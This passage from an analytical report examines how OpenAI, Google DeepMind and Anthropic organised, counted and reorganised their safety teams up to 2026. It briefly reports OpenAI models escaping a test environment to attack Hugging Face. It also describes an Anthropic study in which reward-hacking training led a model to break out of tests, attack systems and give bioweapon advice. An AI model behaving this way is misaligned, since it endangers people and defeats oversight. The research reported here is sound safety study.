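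The verdict on 18 May rested only on how late Musk had sued. Nine advisory jurors reached it in less than two hours, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding, and Musk said he would appeal. The judge had already told the parties that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", as Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reported. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI neglected safety when it closed its teams.

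### Mission Alignment

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, a month before Brundage left, and chose Joshua Achiam to lead it. The team was meant to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that the company had transferred the team's seven employees to other teams and given Achiam the title of "chief futurist".

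The Mission Alignment team had little in common with Superalignment apart from the word "alignment", although The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) called it Superalignment's successor. Superalignment was a technical research group more than three times as large. Mission Alignment promoted the company's mission, which made it more like AGI Readiness, though it doesn't seem to have taken over that team's research either.

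Probably none of the seven belong in the narrow count. The closure is therefore weak evidence of how much technical safety research OpenAI was doing, although it did remove a group whose main job was to remind the rest of the company of its mission. OpenAI does not appear to have said which teams the seven joined. Achiam had also left the company by August 2026, so he held the new post for only about half a year.

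### Preparedness

The Preparedness team lasted longer than the other teams but repeatedly lost its leader. OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, its first head, to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded him but left the role in 2025, and by that December Altman was publicly advertising the job. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead the team in February 2026.

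Scandinaro had been there for five months when OpenAI reorganized the staff around him. On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since Lilian Weng left in 2024, was leaving. All the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at the company, became interim head of Safety Systems under her. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that OpenAI still had a head of Preparedness then.

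The Financial Times reported in mid-August that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken responsibility for particular subjects, with biological and cyber risks assigned to different people. Scandinaro would work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. According to Dent's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (2026), OpenAI called the changes a "streamlining process".

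OpenAI's spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The spokesperson told ETV Bharat that the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026).

Despite the denial, the two accounts agree that different people are responsible for different risks. They differ on whether those people still make up a team. OpenAI's statement does not resolve this, because OpenAI named nobody below Jain and no new head of Preparedness. The safest conclusion is that by August 2026 the Preparedness function still existed but no longer had its own leader. If that counts as a dissolution, it was OpenAI's fourth in 27 months.

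The timing attracted attention because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Preparedness team existed partly to anticipate this kind of dangerous behaviour. In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's cyber capabilities were at or near the level the company calls critical, so it could still act on a dangerous result after the team's reported break-up. The Next Web pointed out that nobody had shown a connection between the break-up and the slowdown, and that OpenAI had not said who decided to slow the work.

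A single team may matter most for risks that span more than one subject. For example, a model that writes malware in order to copy itself to another company's computers concerns both the cyber leader and the self-improvement leader. One person had to consider both subjects under the old arrangement. That job now presumably falls to Jain, who is also responsible for the safeguards on every current product.

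### The Safety and Security Committee

In late May 2024, two weeks after the leaders of Superalignment resigned, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee to advise its board. Its members were Altman and three other directors. Altman's membership was an obvious weakness because he would be helping to review decisions he had made as chief executive. That September, OpenAI removed him from the committee, made Kolter its chairman and gave it the power to delay a model's release.

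Neither Preparedness nor any of the dissolved teams had the committee's power to delay a release. But the committee does not do research, and its members depend on OpenAI's staff to tell them what the models can do and what has gone wrong. If the staff have missed a danger, or have too little time to look for it, the committee may never learn that there was a reason to delay a release.

Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent in September 2026 and became a member of the committee. He had long experience of alignment research and had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He would also attend the board of its commercial arm as a non-voting observer, as Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

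In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He did not think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He added that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices by joining the board.

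David Robinson, OpenAI's safety transparency lead, also left soon afterwards. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026, he argued that OpenAI was not nearly careful enough. He wrote that it releases systems and strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge, whereas the nuclear and aviation industries build in protection beforehand. OpenAI answered that it does pause training or hold back models when it needs to, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

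### Separate teams or integration

OpenAI's main argument for moving safety staff into research is that they can influence a model earlier. A separate team often sees a model only after it has finished training and has a launch date. The team can still ask for a delay or an extra filter, but it can't change how the model learned. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in July 2026 that he wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

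In his memo to staff, Chen added the practical reason that OpenAI was training models much more often and releasing them faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. One person in charge of both research and safety could settle questions that had previously required two departments to agree.

Several AI safety experts outside the company had made a similar case in 2024, telling The Information that separating Superalignment from the other researchers may have been a mistake from the start, since it could set the two groups against each other. Another danger of a central risk team is that the engineers who could act on its warnings never read them.

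The objection is that researchers who depend on a product-minded manager can keep their jobs but lose the chance to work on their subject. A separate team has its own budget, a leader who can defend it and an agenda that other departments can't easily change. When an alignment project and a more capable model need the same chips, someone has a duty to argue for the alignment project. Under Glaese, one executive is responsible for both. If she decides in favour of the model, there may be no senior colleague whose job is to object. Chen's point about speed could support this objection, because a manager with frequent launches is under more pressure to postpone research that won't help with the next one.

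Superalignment's history gives some support to both sides of the debate over separate safety teams. Being separate did not get the team the chips it wanted, but it also never had its own computing budget. It was set apart from the other researchers but still answered to their managers, which is probably the worst combination.

An organization chart can't settle this argument. The simplest test is whether a named person now does each of a closed team's tasks as a main job. Economic research at OpenAI meets this test, because Chatterji took it over. Alignment is less clear, because Glaese's job has grown to include all of safety and a good deal of research. No one outside the company seems to know whose job it now is to tell the board if OpenAI is unprepared for AGI.

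Another way to check whether integration works is to see whether OpenAI publishes at least as much as before on the questions its closed teams studied. *Safety*, OpenAI's list of safety news, has nine entries between 7 October and 9 November 2026, so its staff were still producing safety material. One is about detecting misalignment in frontier models, and another introduces Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. Most of the others are about product releases, misuse and protections for teenagers. Five weeks of announcements can't show a trend. A fair test would sort several years of OpenAI's research by subject and compare the periods before and after each closure.

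The most telling evidence would show who can stop a launch, how often they have tried and how often someone overruled them. The slowdown of August 2026 is the best recent case. Chen's argument would look much stronger if safety researchers working alongside the developers noticed the problem early and got the plans changed. If Altman or the board made the decision after the attack on Hugging Face had embarrassed the company, the slowdown would be weak evidence about integration.

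Robinson's experience is some evidence against Chen. He worked on one launch after another, where integration is meant to give safety staff influence. He wrote that he should have stayed to fight for a change in OpenAI's thinking, but that the company's pace had made this nearly impossible (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). However, his main job was to oversee reports, and a researcher who helps train the models might have had more success.

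On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was starting assessments by the outside organizations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their staff will work in a secure area on OpenAI's premises and independently evaluate how well the company aligns, safeguards and monitors its models. The rules cover conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors will examine models and safeguards, not the company's management. But if they can ask employees who has raised concerns and what happened next, they could learn more about whether integration works than anyone has been able to establish from job titles.

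## Google DeepMind: merger, consolidation and growth

Google DeepMind also moved safety staff closer to the people who build its models. Unlike OpenAI, it kept its main AGI safety team while doing so, and that team nearly doubled in less than two years.

### Where the merger put safety staff

Google announced on 20 April 2023 that it was merging DeepMind with Google Brain. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told staff that the new unit needed more speed and simpler decisions. He named executives for product and research, and a board to oversee scientific progress, but nobody for safety.

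The merger left Google's safety staff in two divisions. DeepMind's alignment researchers joined the new unit with the rest of DeepMind. Google's responsible AI researchers stayed in Google Research under James Manyika, according to the company's merger announcement, *Google Deepmind*. The responsible AI researchers therefore worked in a different division from most of the people building Gemini for a year.

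In April 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in *Building for our AI future* that he was moving the responsible AI teams from Research to Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently joined Google's central Trust and Safety team, which was investing more in testing AI. UKTN (2024) reported that Google wanted a more unified department that could build safety research into development. OpenAI's managers later made the same case for integration.

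The transfers raised the broad count for Google DeepMind but not for Google as a whole. Pichai did not say how many people moved.

Google DeepMind had also announced an AI Safety and Alignment organization in early 2024. According to *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), it brought together the AGI Safety and Alignment team, Gemini Safety and a third group, Voices of All in Alignment, which worked on methods for models that serve people with different values and viewpoints.

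Only the AGI team clearly belongs in the narrow count. Anca Dragan led the whole organization, so she was responsible both for preparing for AGI and for making the current product safe. At OpenAI in early 2024, Superalignment and Safety Systems did those jobs under different leaders.

Google DeepMind also had two councils that worked alongside these teams. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes an AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, which recommends safety measures, and a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the senior director of responsibility, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council.

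Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI team, told Wiblin in December 2025 that his team's role was also advisory. If he thought a model was unsafe, he would tell Dragan, who could recommend against launching it, but Pichai could overrule them both. Shah disliked the idea of a veto because it assumed that safety staff and the company were adversaries. An advisory role is reasonable for a team whose bosses mostly agree with it, though a veto would matter only when they disagreed.

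By then Dragan, who had started as head of safety, co-led post-training for Gemini, the stage after initial training at which developers shape a model's behaviour. This gave safety staff a powerful ally close to the product, but the person who would take their objections to senior management was also partly responsible for releasing the model.

### Growth of 39 and 37 per cent

Shah and colleagues reported in August 2024 that the AGI team had grown by 39 per cent in the previous year and by 37 per cent so far that year. Multiplying the two gives the total growth since the end of 2022:

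1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90

The lead's range of 30 to 50 people in August 2024 therefore implies about 16 to 26 people at the end of 2022.

| Where the boundary is drawn | End of 2022 | End of 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest defensible team | 16 | 22 | 30 |
| Largest defensible team | 26 | 36 | 50 |

Only the last column comes from the team. The team chose its own boundary for the growth rates and gave no headcount for any earlier date. The other columns are based on the assumption that the same rates hold at both ends of the range.

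The percentages include both hires and transfers. The 2023 figure also covers the period of the merger, which could have brought in researchers from Brain, so some of the 39 per cent may have come from reorganization.

Assuming a whole number of people narrows the range a little. For a final headcount between 30 and 50, only the series 23, 32 and 44 comes close to both percentages, and the increase from 32 to 44 is 37.5 per cent, which most people would round to 38. If the team counted part-time staff as fractions, many other series would fit, so 44 is only a guess.

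According to the table, the team gained between 8 and 14 people in the first eight months of 2024. Kokotajlo estimated that about 14 of OpenAI's AGI safety staff left in roughly the same period. The two figures aren't quite comparable because he didn't count new hires, but DeepMind's team was clearly growing while OpenAI's was shrinking.

Members of OpenAI's Superalignment team had complained of too little compute, but in early 2025 Shah said that people were by far his Google DeepMind team's scarcest resource and that a lack of compute was not holding up any current project. He guessed that a small percentage increase in staff would do about ten times as much good as the same percentage increase in compute. Shah was recruiting when he wrote this, so he had a reason to make the team sound well supplied. His team was also not trying to run automated alignment researchers at scale, which was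 the plan that made Superalignment need so much compute.

### From research to production

Two years after the growth figures, Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their team had begun to "focus more on landing things in production". This means getting a safety method to work inside the Gemini models and systems that Google runs.

Frontier Safety changed the most. Its staff work on the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's rules for recognizing and responding to dangerous capabilities in a model. When Google published the first version in 2024, the AGI team did much of the work itself. By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar wrote, the work was "spread across a huge number of teams across Google". For example, partner teams had developed the tests for harmful manipulation and cyberattacks, and Google's security staff had helped build monitoring for AI agents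 that the company uses internally.

The interpretability researchers moved in the same direction. In 2024 they had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, tools that try to break a model's internal activity into separate features that people can recognize. They got mostly negative results when they tried these tools on practical problems, and shifted most of their effort to other subjects. One was probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity as it runs. The researchers helped Google put probes into production to catch misuse, which was complicated because it affected many parts of Google's infrastructure.

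The team also set up a new area called Deep Alignment. Its researchers look for methods that align current Gemini models and are likely to carry over to later ones, then work with the Gemini teams to put them into use. The AGI team had avoided working on Gemini's immediate priorities because the work took a lot of effort and seemed to reveal little about future risks. Shah and Farquhar gave three reasons for the change. Current models probably resemble the systems that will greatly speed up AI research closely enough for alignment methods to transfer. Choices made now may shape how later models behave. And if AI progress is very fast, a Gemini model could soon be the system that drives AI research, so it would need to be aligned.

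The third reason would justify the change even if the first were wrong, but it assumes that capable AI will arrive soon. If it takes longer, the team will have spent some of its best researchers' time on models that Google soon replaces. The team has continued its longer-term work on supervising systems more capable than people, though it had not yet published most of its recent experiments in that area.

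Farquhar and Shah (2026) acknowledged in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that their focus on future systems had probably made them late to useful work on present ones. They also expected a growing share of the team's effort to go into implementation.

### Why a later headcount is harder to read

A count of the AGI team in 2024 covered most of the people at Google who tested models for catastrophic risks. The same count in 2026 would miss many of the people doing this work, because they are in other teams. But adding everyone in those teams would include people who spend a few hours a month on the Framework and the rest of their time on ordinary security or product work.

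Suppose a team of 40 has 10 people testing for dangerous capabilities. The company gives the tests to 60 people in other departments, who each spend a quarter of their time on them, and the original 10 move to alignment work within the team. The narrow count, which includes only full-time staff, stays at 40 and excludes the extra work. The number of people involved in safety rises to 100, an increase of 150 per cent, and the full-time equivalent rises to 55, an increase of 37.5 per cent.

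The move to production also blurs the boundary, because a researcher who finds out why Gemini misbehaves and helps to retrain it is doing both alignment research and product work. Google DeepMind advertised a job of this kind, *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*. The scientist would work in Gemini Safety, collaborate closely with the AGI team and the Gemini post-training organization, and develop methods to make models "deeply safe and aligned". In 2024 an outsider might have included everyone in Gemini Safety in the broad count only, but that would be hard to defend for this post.

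The 2025 survey page *Google Deepmind* lists a Mitigations group and a Loss of Control group among the company's safety teams. The Mitigations group's work includes banning accounts, training models to refuse requests and resisting jailbreaks. The Loss of Control group tests models for misalignment and works on ways to contain it. Adding up the whole list would therefore mix narrow and broad definitions of safety work.

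Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a size for the AGI team since the range from August 2024. Farquhar and Shah announced "multiple roles, across all areas" of the team's recent work, without saying how many. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), an advertisement from 22 July, offered $174,000 to $253,000 a year plus equity for a job in San Francisco, Mountain View or New York. People could also apply in Britain. The openings suggest that the team was trying to grow, but some hires could be replacements for people who had left.

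### Criticism of Google's safety reporting

Critics objected in 2024 that the Frontier Safety Framework contained no commitments. Shah and colleagues agreed, but replied that the science was at an early stage, that best practice would have to change, and that what mattered was whether the company did the work. They cited their tests of Gemini 1.5, which they thought were sufficient to rule out extreme risk with high confidence.

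Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. The company had agreed in the White House commitments of 2023 to publish such reports. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) called the omission an apparent violation of promises that Google had made to the US government and at international summits.

Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said in early April that the release was "experimental" and that Google had already run safety tests. She said the company would publish a model card, a short document about a model and its testing, when it launched the finished version. But when she said this, Google had already made the model available to all its free users.

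Google then published a six-page model card. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, called its information about safety testing "meager". A Google spokesperson said any suggestion that the company had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and promised a fuller technical report when the model became generally available.

According to a timeline kept by PauseAI, an activist group that campaigns against the rapid development of AI, Google added a mention of outside testers to the card on 28 April but did not identify them. Technical reports published up to June did not name the testers or state whether governments had taken part. PauseAI argued that Google had broken the spirit of one summit commitment by publishing nearly a month late, and had explicitly broken another by not disclosing any government role, even when reporters asked. *British lawmakers accuse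 Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August, published by PauseAI, accusing the company of violating the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed at a summit in 2024.

PauseAI has an obvious interest in making the charge, but nobody disputes the month's delay. The disagreement is over whether a company can release a model to the public, call it experimental and count the delay from a later date. A reader of the White House commitments would probably not expect that exception.

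None of this shows that Google had too few safety staff or that they skipped the tests. Shah has argued that a company need not repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities before every launch. He thinks AI progress is fairly continuous, so a model is unlikely to pass the danger threshold if the previous one scored well below it. He also argues that tying the tests to launches pushes staff to make them quick. He made an exception for tests of a model's inclination to behave badly, because that inclination can change a lot between versions. His argument could justify a launch without new capability tests, but it does not explain why Google took weeks to describe tests it said it had finished.

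A later dispute had more to do with how Google had divided its safety work. Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the safety report on Gemini 3 Pro and suspected Google of burying inconvenient results, including some on persuasion. Shah, the head of AGI safety, replied that the report's main purpose was to record a formal decision that the model was safe to release. He was confident that nobody had tried to hide the persuasion results, but he couldn't say much about them because a separate team had produced them.

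### Departures and new leaders

Google DeepMind does not appear to have had a public wave of safety resignations like OpenAI's in 2024, or to have closed its main AGI safety team, but individuals did leave. In February 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute announced that it had hired Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind, according to UKTN. Farquhar and Shah wrote that many former members of their team still worked full time on safety, at places including Anthropic, OpenAI and the British institute. They gave no numbers, so the team's turnover is unknown.

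The best-known people to leave in 2026 did not work on safety. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for predicting the structure of proteins, announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*, treated his move and several others as a problem for Google's position in the AI race.

Hassabis also gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind in 2026. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he and Pichai announced that Hassabis would become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, would take over. They announced no change to the safety teams. Shah had told Wiblin that Hassabis founded DeepMind partly out of concern about AGI safety, and that the company funded a safety team when nobody required it to. Hassabis said he would continue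 to advise Kavukcuoglu. Kavukcuoglu's responsibilities include developing Gemini and running its app, and the AGI team's leaders now need his support for work that will not improve the next release.

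## Anthropic: safety teams in a fast-growing company

Anthropic's *Alignment*, a web page about one of its research teams, describes the company as "an AI safety and research company". Anthropic had about 40 employees in April 2022, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026), and the description was easy to accept then. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts the number at about 5,300 by September 2026, citing the prospectus for Anthropic's planned sale of shares. Many of the newer employees build or sell Claude, the company's family of AI models.

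### The five groups

Five groups do most of Anthropic's safety and security work. Only the Frontier Red Team seems to have public headcounts for more than one date.

| Group | Main work | Leaders | Size figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Studying the risks of models and training Claude to be honest and harmless | Jan Leike, Evan Hubinger | 10–50 (outside estimate, 2024) |
| Interpretability | Finding out how language models work internally | Chris Olah | – |
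| Frontier Red Team | Testing for dangerous capabilities | Logan Graham | 11 (late 2024), about 15 (September 2025) |
| Safeguards | Preventing and detecting misuse | Mrinank Sharma (research team only, until February 2026) | – |
| Security | Protecting models and company systems | – | – |

Interpretability is the easiest group to classify, and its researchers belong in the narrow count. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks many of the risks of AI come from not understanding how the models work internally.

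The Alignment team is harder to classify. Its members test whether models stay honest in unusual circumstances, but they also produce training data for Claude and work on its persona, the character it presents to users. The persona work is part of making a product, so an outsider who counts only research on future systems might leave out some of the team. The same problem arises at Google DeepMind, where the AGI safety team now helps align Gemini.

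Graham has led Anthropic's Frontier Red Team since November 2022, according to a CV supplied for a congressional hearing (Graham, 2025). Anthropic had earlier paid crowdworkers to attack its models. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) focuses instead on abilities that could matter to national security, which crowdworkers would be poorly placed to test.

The newsletter Ben's Bites, summarizing a Wall Street Journal article, put Anthropic's red team at 11 people in late 2024. Goldman (2025), in *Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models*, reported about 15 members the following September, including a bioengineering expert and three physicists. If "about 15" means 14 to 16, the team grew by 27 to 45 per cent in roughly nine months.

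These figures cast some doubt on the 2025 LessWrong estimate that Anthropic had 40 full-time equivalents in technical safety. If the 40 included the red team, only about 25 people were left for alignment and interpretability together, which seems low for two large research programmes.

Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists 50 posts on alignment, 38 by the red team and 35 on interpretability. These counts do not settle how the teams compare, because the red team's total is high partly because publishing is one of its duties. Graham told Goldman he knew of no other team with the explicit job of finding these risks as fast as possible "and telling the world about them".

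Anthropic's red team belonged to the policy division under Jack Clark, a cofounder, while the company's other safety and security teams reported to technical managers. Clark called this a "very intentional decision". It kept the people who look for dangers separate from the managers who train the models. But policy staff also lobby governments, and alarming test results can help them do so. Jen Weedon, who researches red-teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that the arrangement probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington and showed how "security and safety talk doubles as strategy".

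In March 2026, Anthropic combined the red team with two others in a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, again under Clark (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks*, 2026). The red team kept its name, so it was reorganized rather than dissolved.

Safeguards employs a wider mix of people. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. Most of them belong only in the broad count. The exceptions would be in Sharma's research team, which studied misalignment as well as misuse.

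In July 2026, Anthropic was recruiting 32 safety and security specialists to prevent misuse such as weapons development, cybercrime and fraud, according to *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated summary from the OECD. Some of these vacancies may have been for replacements.

The security staff protect the company against outside attackers and disloyal insiders. Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, a guide for job candidates, also describes staff who build tools that let other engineers work securely without becoming security experts.

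### What Anthropic hired OpenAI's researchers to do

Jan Leike joined Anthropic in late May 2024, about two weeks after resigning from OpenAI. His new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, according to Data Phoenix's *Jan Leike joined Anthropic as an alignment team lead*. The work was close to Superalignment's programme but had no public deadline or promised share of computing power. Leike reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer.

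Anthropic expected the people it already employed on scalable oversight to report to Leike as his team took shape, so the team's size would overstate how many people the company had added. On his website, Leike later listed resistance to jailbreaks among the team's subjects, which is useful for the current Claude as well as for later systems. The company has also continued the older programme. Its *Automated alignment researchers* describes a study in which models worked on weak-to-strong supervision.

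Several of Leike's former colleagues, including Schulman, also moved to Anthropic in 2024. Such moves raise one company's narrow count and lower another's without changing the number of experienced researchers in the field. They may still lead to more research if the new employer gives people more computing power or fewer interruptions.

Andrea Vallone moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in January 2026. At OpenAI she had founded the Model Policy research team and studied how chatbots should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental illness. Her work there belonged in the broad count. At Anthropic she joined the alignment team under Leike, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Someone counting by team would now put her in the narrow count, even if she continued the same research.

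### How the scaling policy created safety jobs

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets rules for adding safeguards as models approach dangerous levels of capability. Under the policy, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees how the company carries it out. Most of the jobs that depend on the policy are in the teams that test the models and build the safeguards.

The Frontier Red Team does much of the testing. According to daily.dev's *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, Anthropic employee Robert Heaton advertised for research engineers to build and run the RSP's evaluations, and for research scientists specializing in biosecurity, cybersecurity and autonomy. In March 2025, Anthropic reported in *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* that its models were approaching, and sometimes exceeding, undergraduate-level skill in cybersecurity and had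 expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology. It judged them still below the thresholds for substantially greater risk to national security.

Later that year, the red team's results led Anthropic to apply AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for the first time, when it released Claude Opus 4. Goldman said the level applies to models that give significant help to people trying to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic called its decision "precautionary and provisional". Under ASL-3, it added stronger protection against theft of the model and filters to block answers that could help someone build a weapon.

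Anthropic needed people to build and maintain those filters. The recruiting post *Come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* cited the risk behind the ASL-3 decision as the reason the company needed more machine learning staff. Applicants did not need safety experience. This is one of the clearest public examples of a company's own safety rules leading it to hire.

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it gave up commitments to act alone, including a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Critics were still disputing the change with the company that autumn, in exchanges covered by *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The rewrite also weakened managers' commercial reason to hire safety staff, because under the old pledge a shortage of people to build safeguards could in principle have delayed a new model.

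The new policy relies partly on public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, set out in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The company wrote that many of these goals "will need large company-wide efforts" involving people in different departments. Anthropic does not appear to have promised a minimum number of safety staff or a fixed share of its budget. As at Google DeepMind, the size of its safety teams will not reflect the extra work if it meets the goals by borrowing people from other departments.

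### Is the whole company a safety company?

The argument for counting most of Anthropic's staff as safety staff starts with how the research is funded. Anthropic's researchers want to study the most capable models, which are expensive to train and run, and revenue from customers pays for them. In 2022, before it had a product, Anthropic raised $580 million, largely for infrastructure to study more powerful models. Amodei has also argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he is right, the staff who sell Claude help fund safety research, and their sales reward the company for doing it well.

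The people who train models have a stronger claim than the salespeople. Much of a model's later training uses reinforcement learning environments, automated tasks that reward it for succeeding. If a task is flawed, the model may learn to collect the reward by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that faulty environments had contributed disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

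Anthropic's researchers tested this by deliberately training a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other computer systems. It would also give advice on making bioweapons to satisfy an automated grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. So an engineer who fixes a faulty task can do a lot for alignment without being on an alignment team.

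But by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff were producing environments faster than its monitoring systems could check them, and the humans who had to judge the flagged ones fell behind. In April the company stopped all changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of those in use. Some employees were creating risks and others were trying to catch them. The main reason to measure the safety share is to see whether the second group is keeping up with the first, which a count that combines them can't show.

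Counting every employee as safety staff also makes the safety share a poor measure, because the share can never fall. It would stay at 100 per cent even if Anthropic closed its interpretability team and hired the same number of salespeople. OpenAI could also claim 100 per cent by pointing to its mission. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) put Anthropic's staff at roughly 2,300 at the end of 2025. With the LessWrong estimate of 40, the narrow safety share would be less than 2 per cent. Even if the true narrow count were five times as high, the share would be under 9 per cent.

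One way to separate safety jobs from other jobs is to ask whether a job would exist in much the same form at a company with no interest in catastrophic risk. Such a company would still need salespeople, accountants and most of Anthropic's product engineers, as well as staff to ban abusive users, though perhaps fewer of them. It would have much less reason to employ people to look for signs of deception inside a model. Model-training staff are still hard to classify, and the fairest method is probably to count the time they spend finding and fixing unintended behaviour.

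People left out of the count can still affect safety. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its most advanced model, Claude Mythos, from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access to more than 50 organizations instead. Mike Krieger and Ben Mann, who run the company's unit for experimental products and would not be in the narrow count, oversaw the limited release. Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, told Goldman that the real test was whether Anthropic would put its business interests second to national security concerns. The Mythos decision, which a headcount would not capture, is some evidence that it will.

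In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and described its approach as different from a typical company's, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, and that the company wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

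### The resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma resigned in February 2026, about a year after his Safeguards Research team started. The team had studied misuse, misalignment and chatbots that flatter their users. In his farewell letter, Sharma wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" and that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

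The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* treated this as a sign that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles, and linked it to the company's defence work and need to raise money. Sharma was less specific. He wrote that he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society generally, and the passages quoted in the press do not name a decision he opposed. Eastern Eye's *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma quits Anthropic to study poetry* quoted his view that the world was in peril from several connected crises, "not just from AI, or bioweapons". His letter is evidence of commercial pressure inside Anthropic, but weaker evidence than Leike's complaint that OpenAI had left his team short of computing power.

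Jacob Coxon made a more direct accusation when he resigned in September, saying that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He had reached this judgement after three years at Anthropic, according to *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026). It is unclear whether he was on the safety staff. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) called him both an engineer and a researcher. His resignation is evidence of how one insider saw the danger, but it may not have reduced either count.

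More surprisingly, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger could evidently say this in public and keep his job, whereas many people who left OpenAI before May 2024 risked losing their shares if they criticized the company. He was also conceding that the safety teams, after several years of hiring, did not yet have an answer to the problem they were meant to solve.

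Anthropic does not appear to have had a wave of safety resignations like OpenAI's in 2024, but its turnover figures are not public. Its employees also had a growing financial reason to stay. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, so anyone who left between those dates and forfeited unvested shares gave up a lot of money. The small number of public resignations is therefore weak evidence that the remaining staff were satisfied.

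### The transfer of 150 engineers

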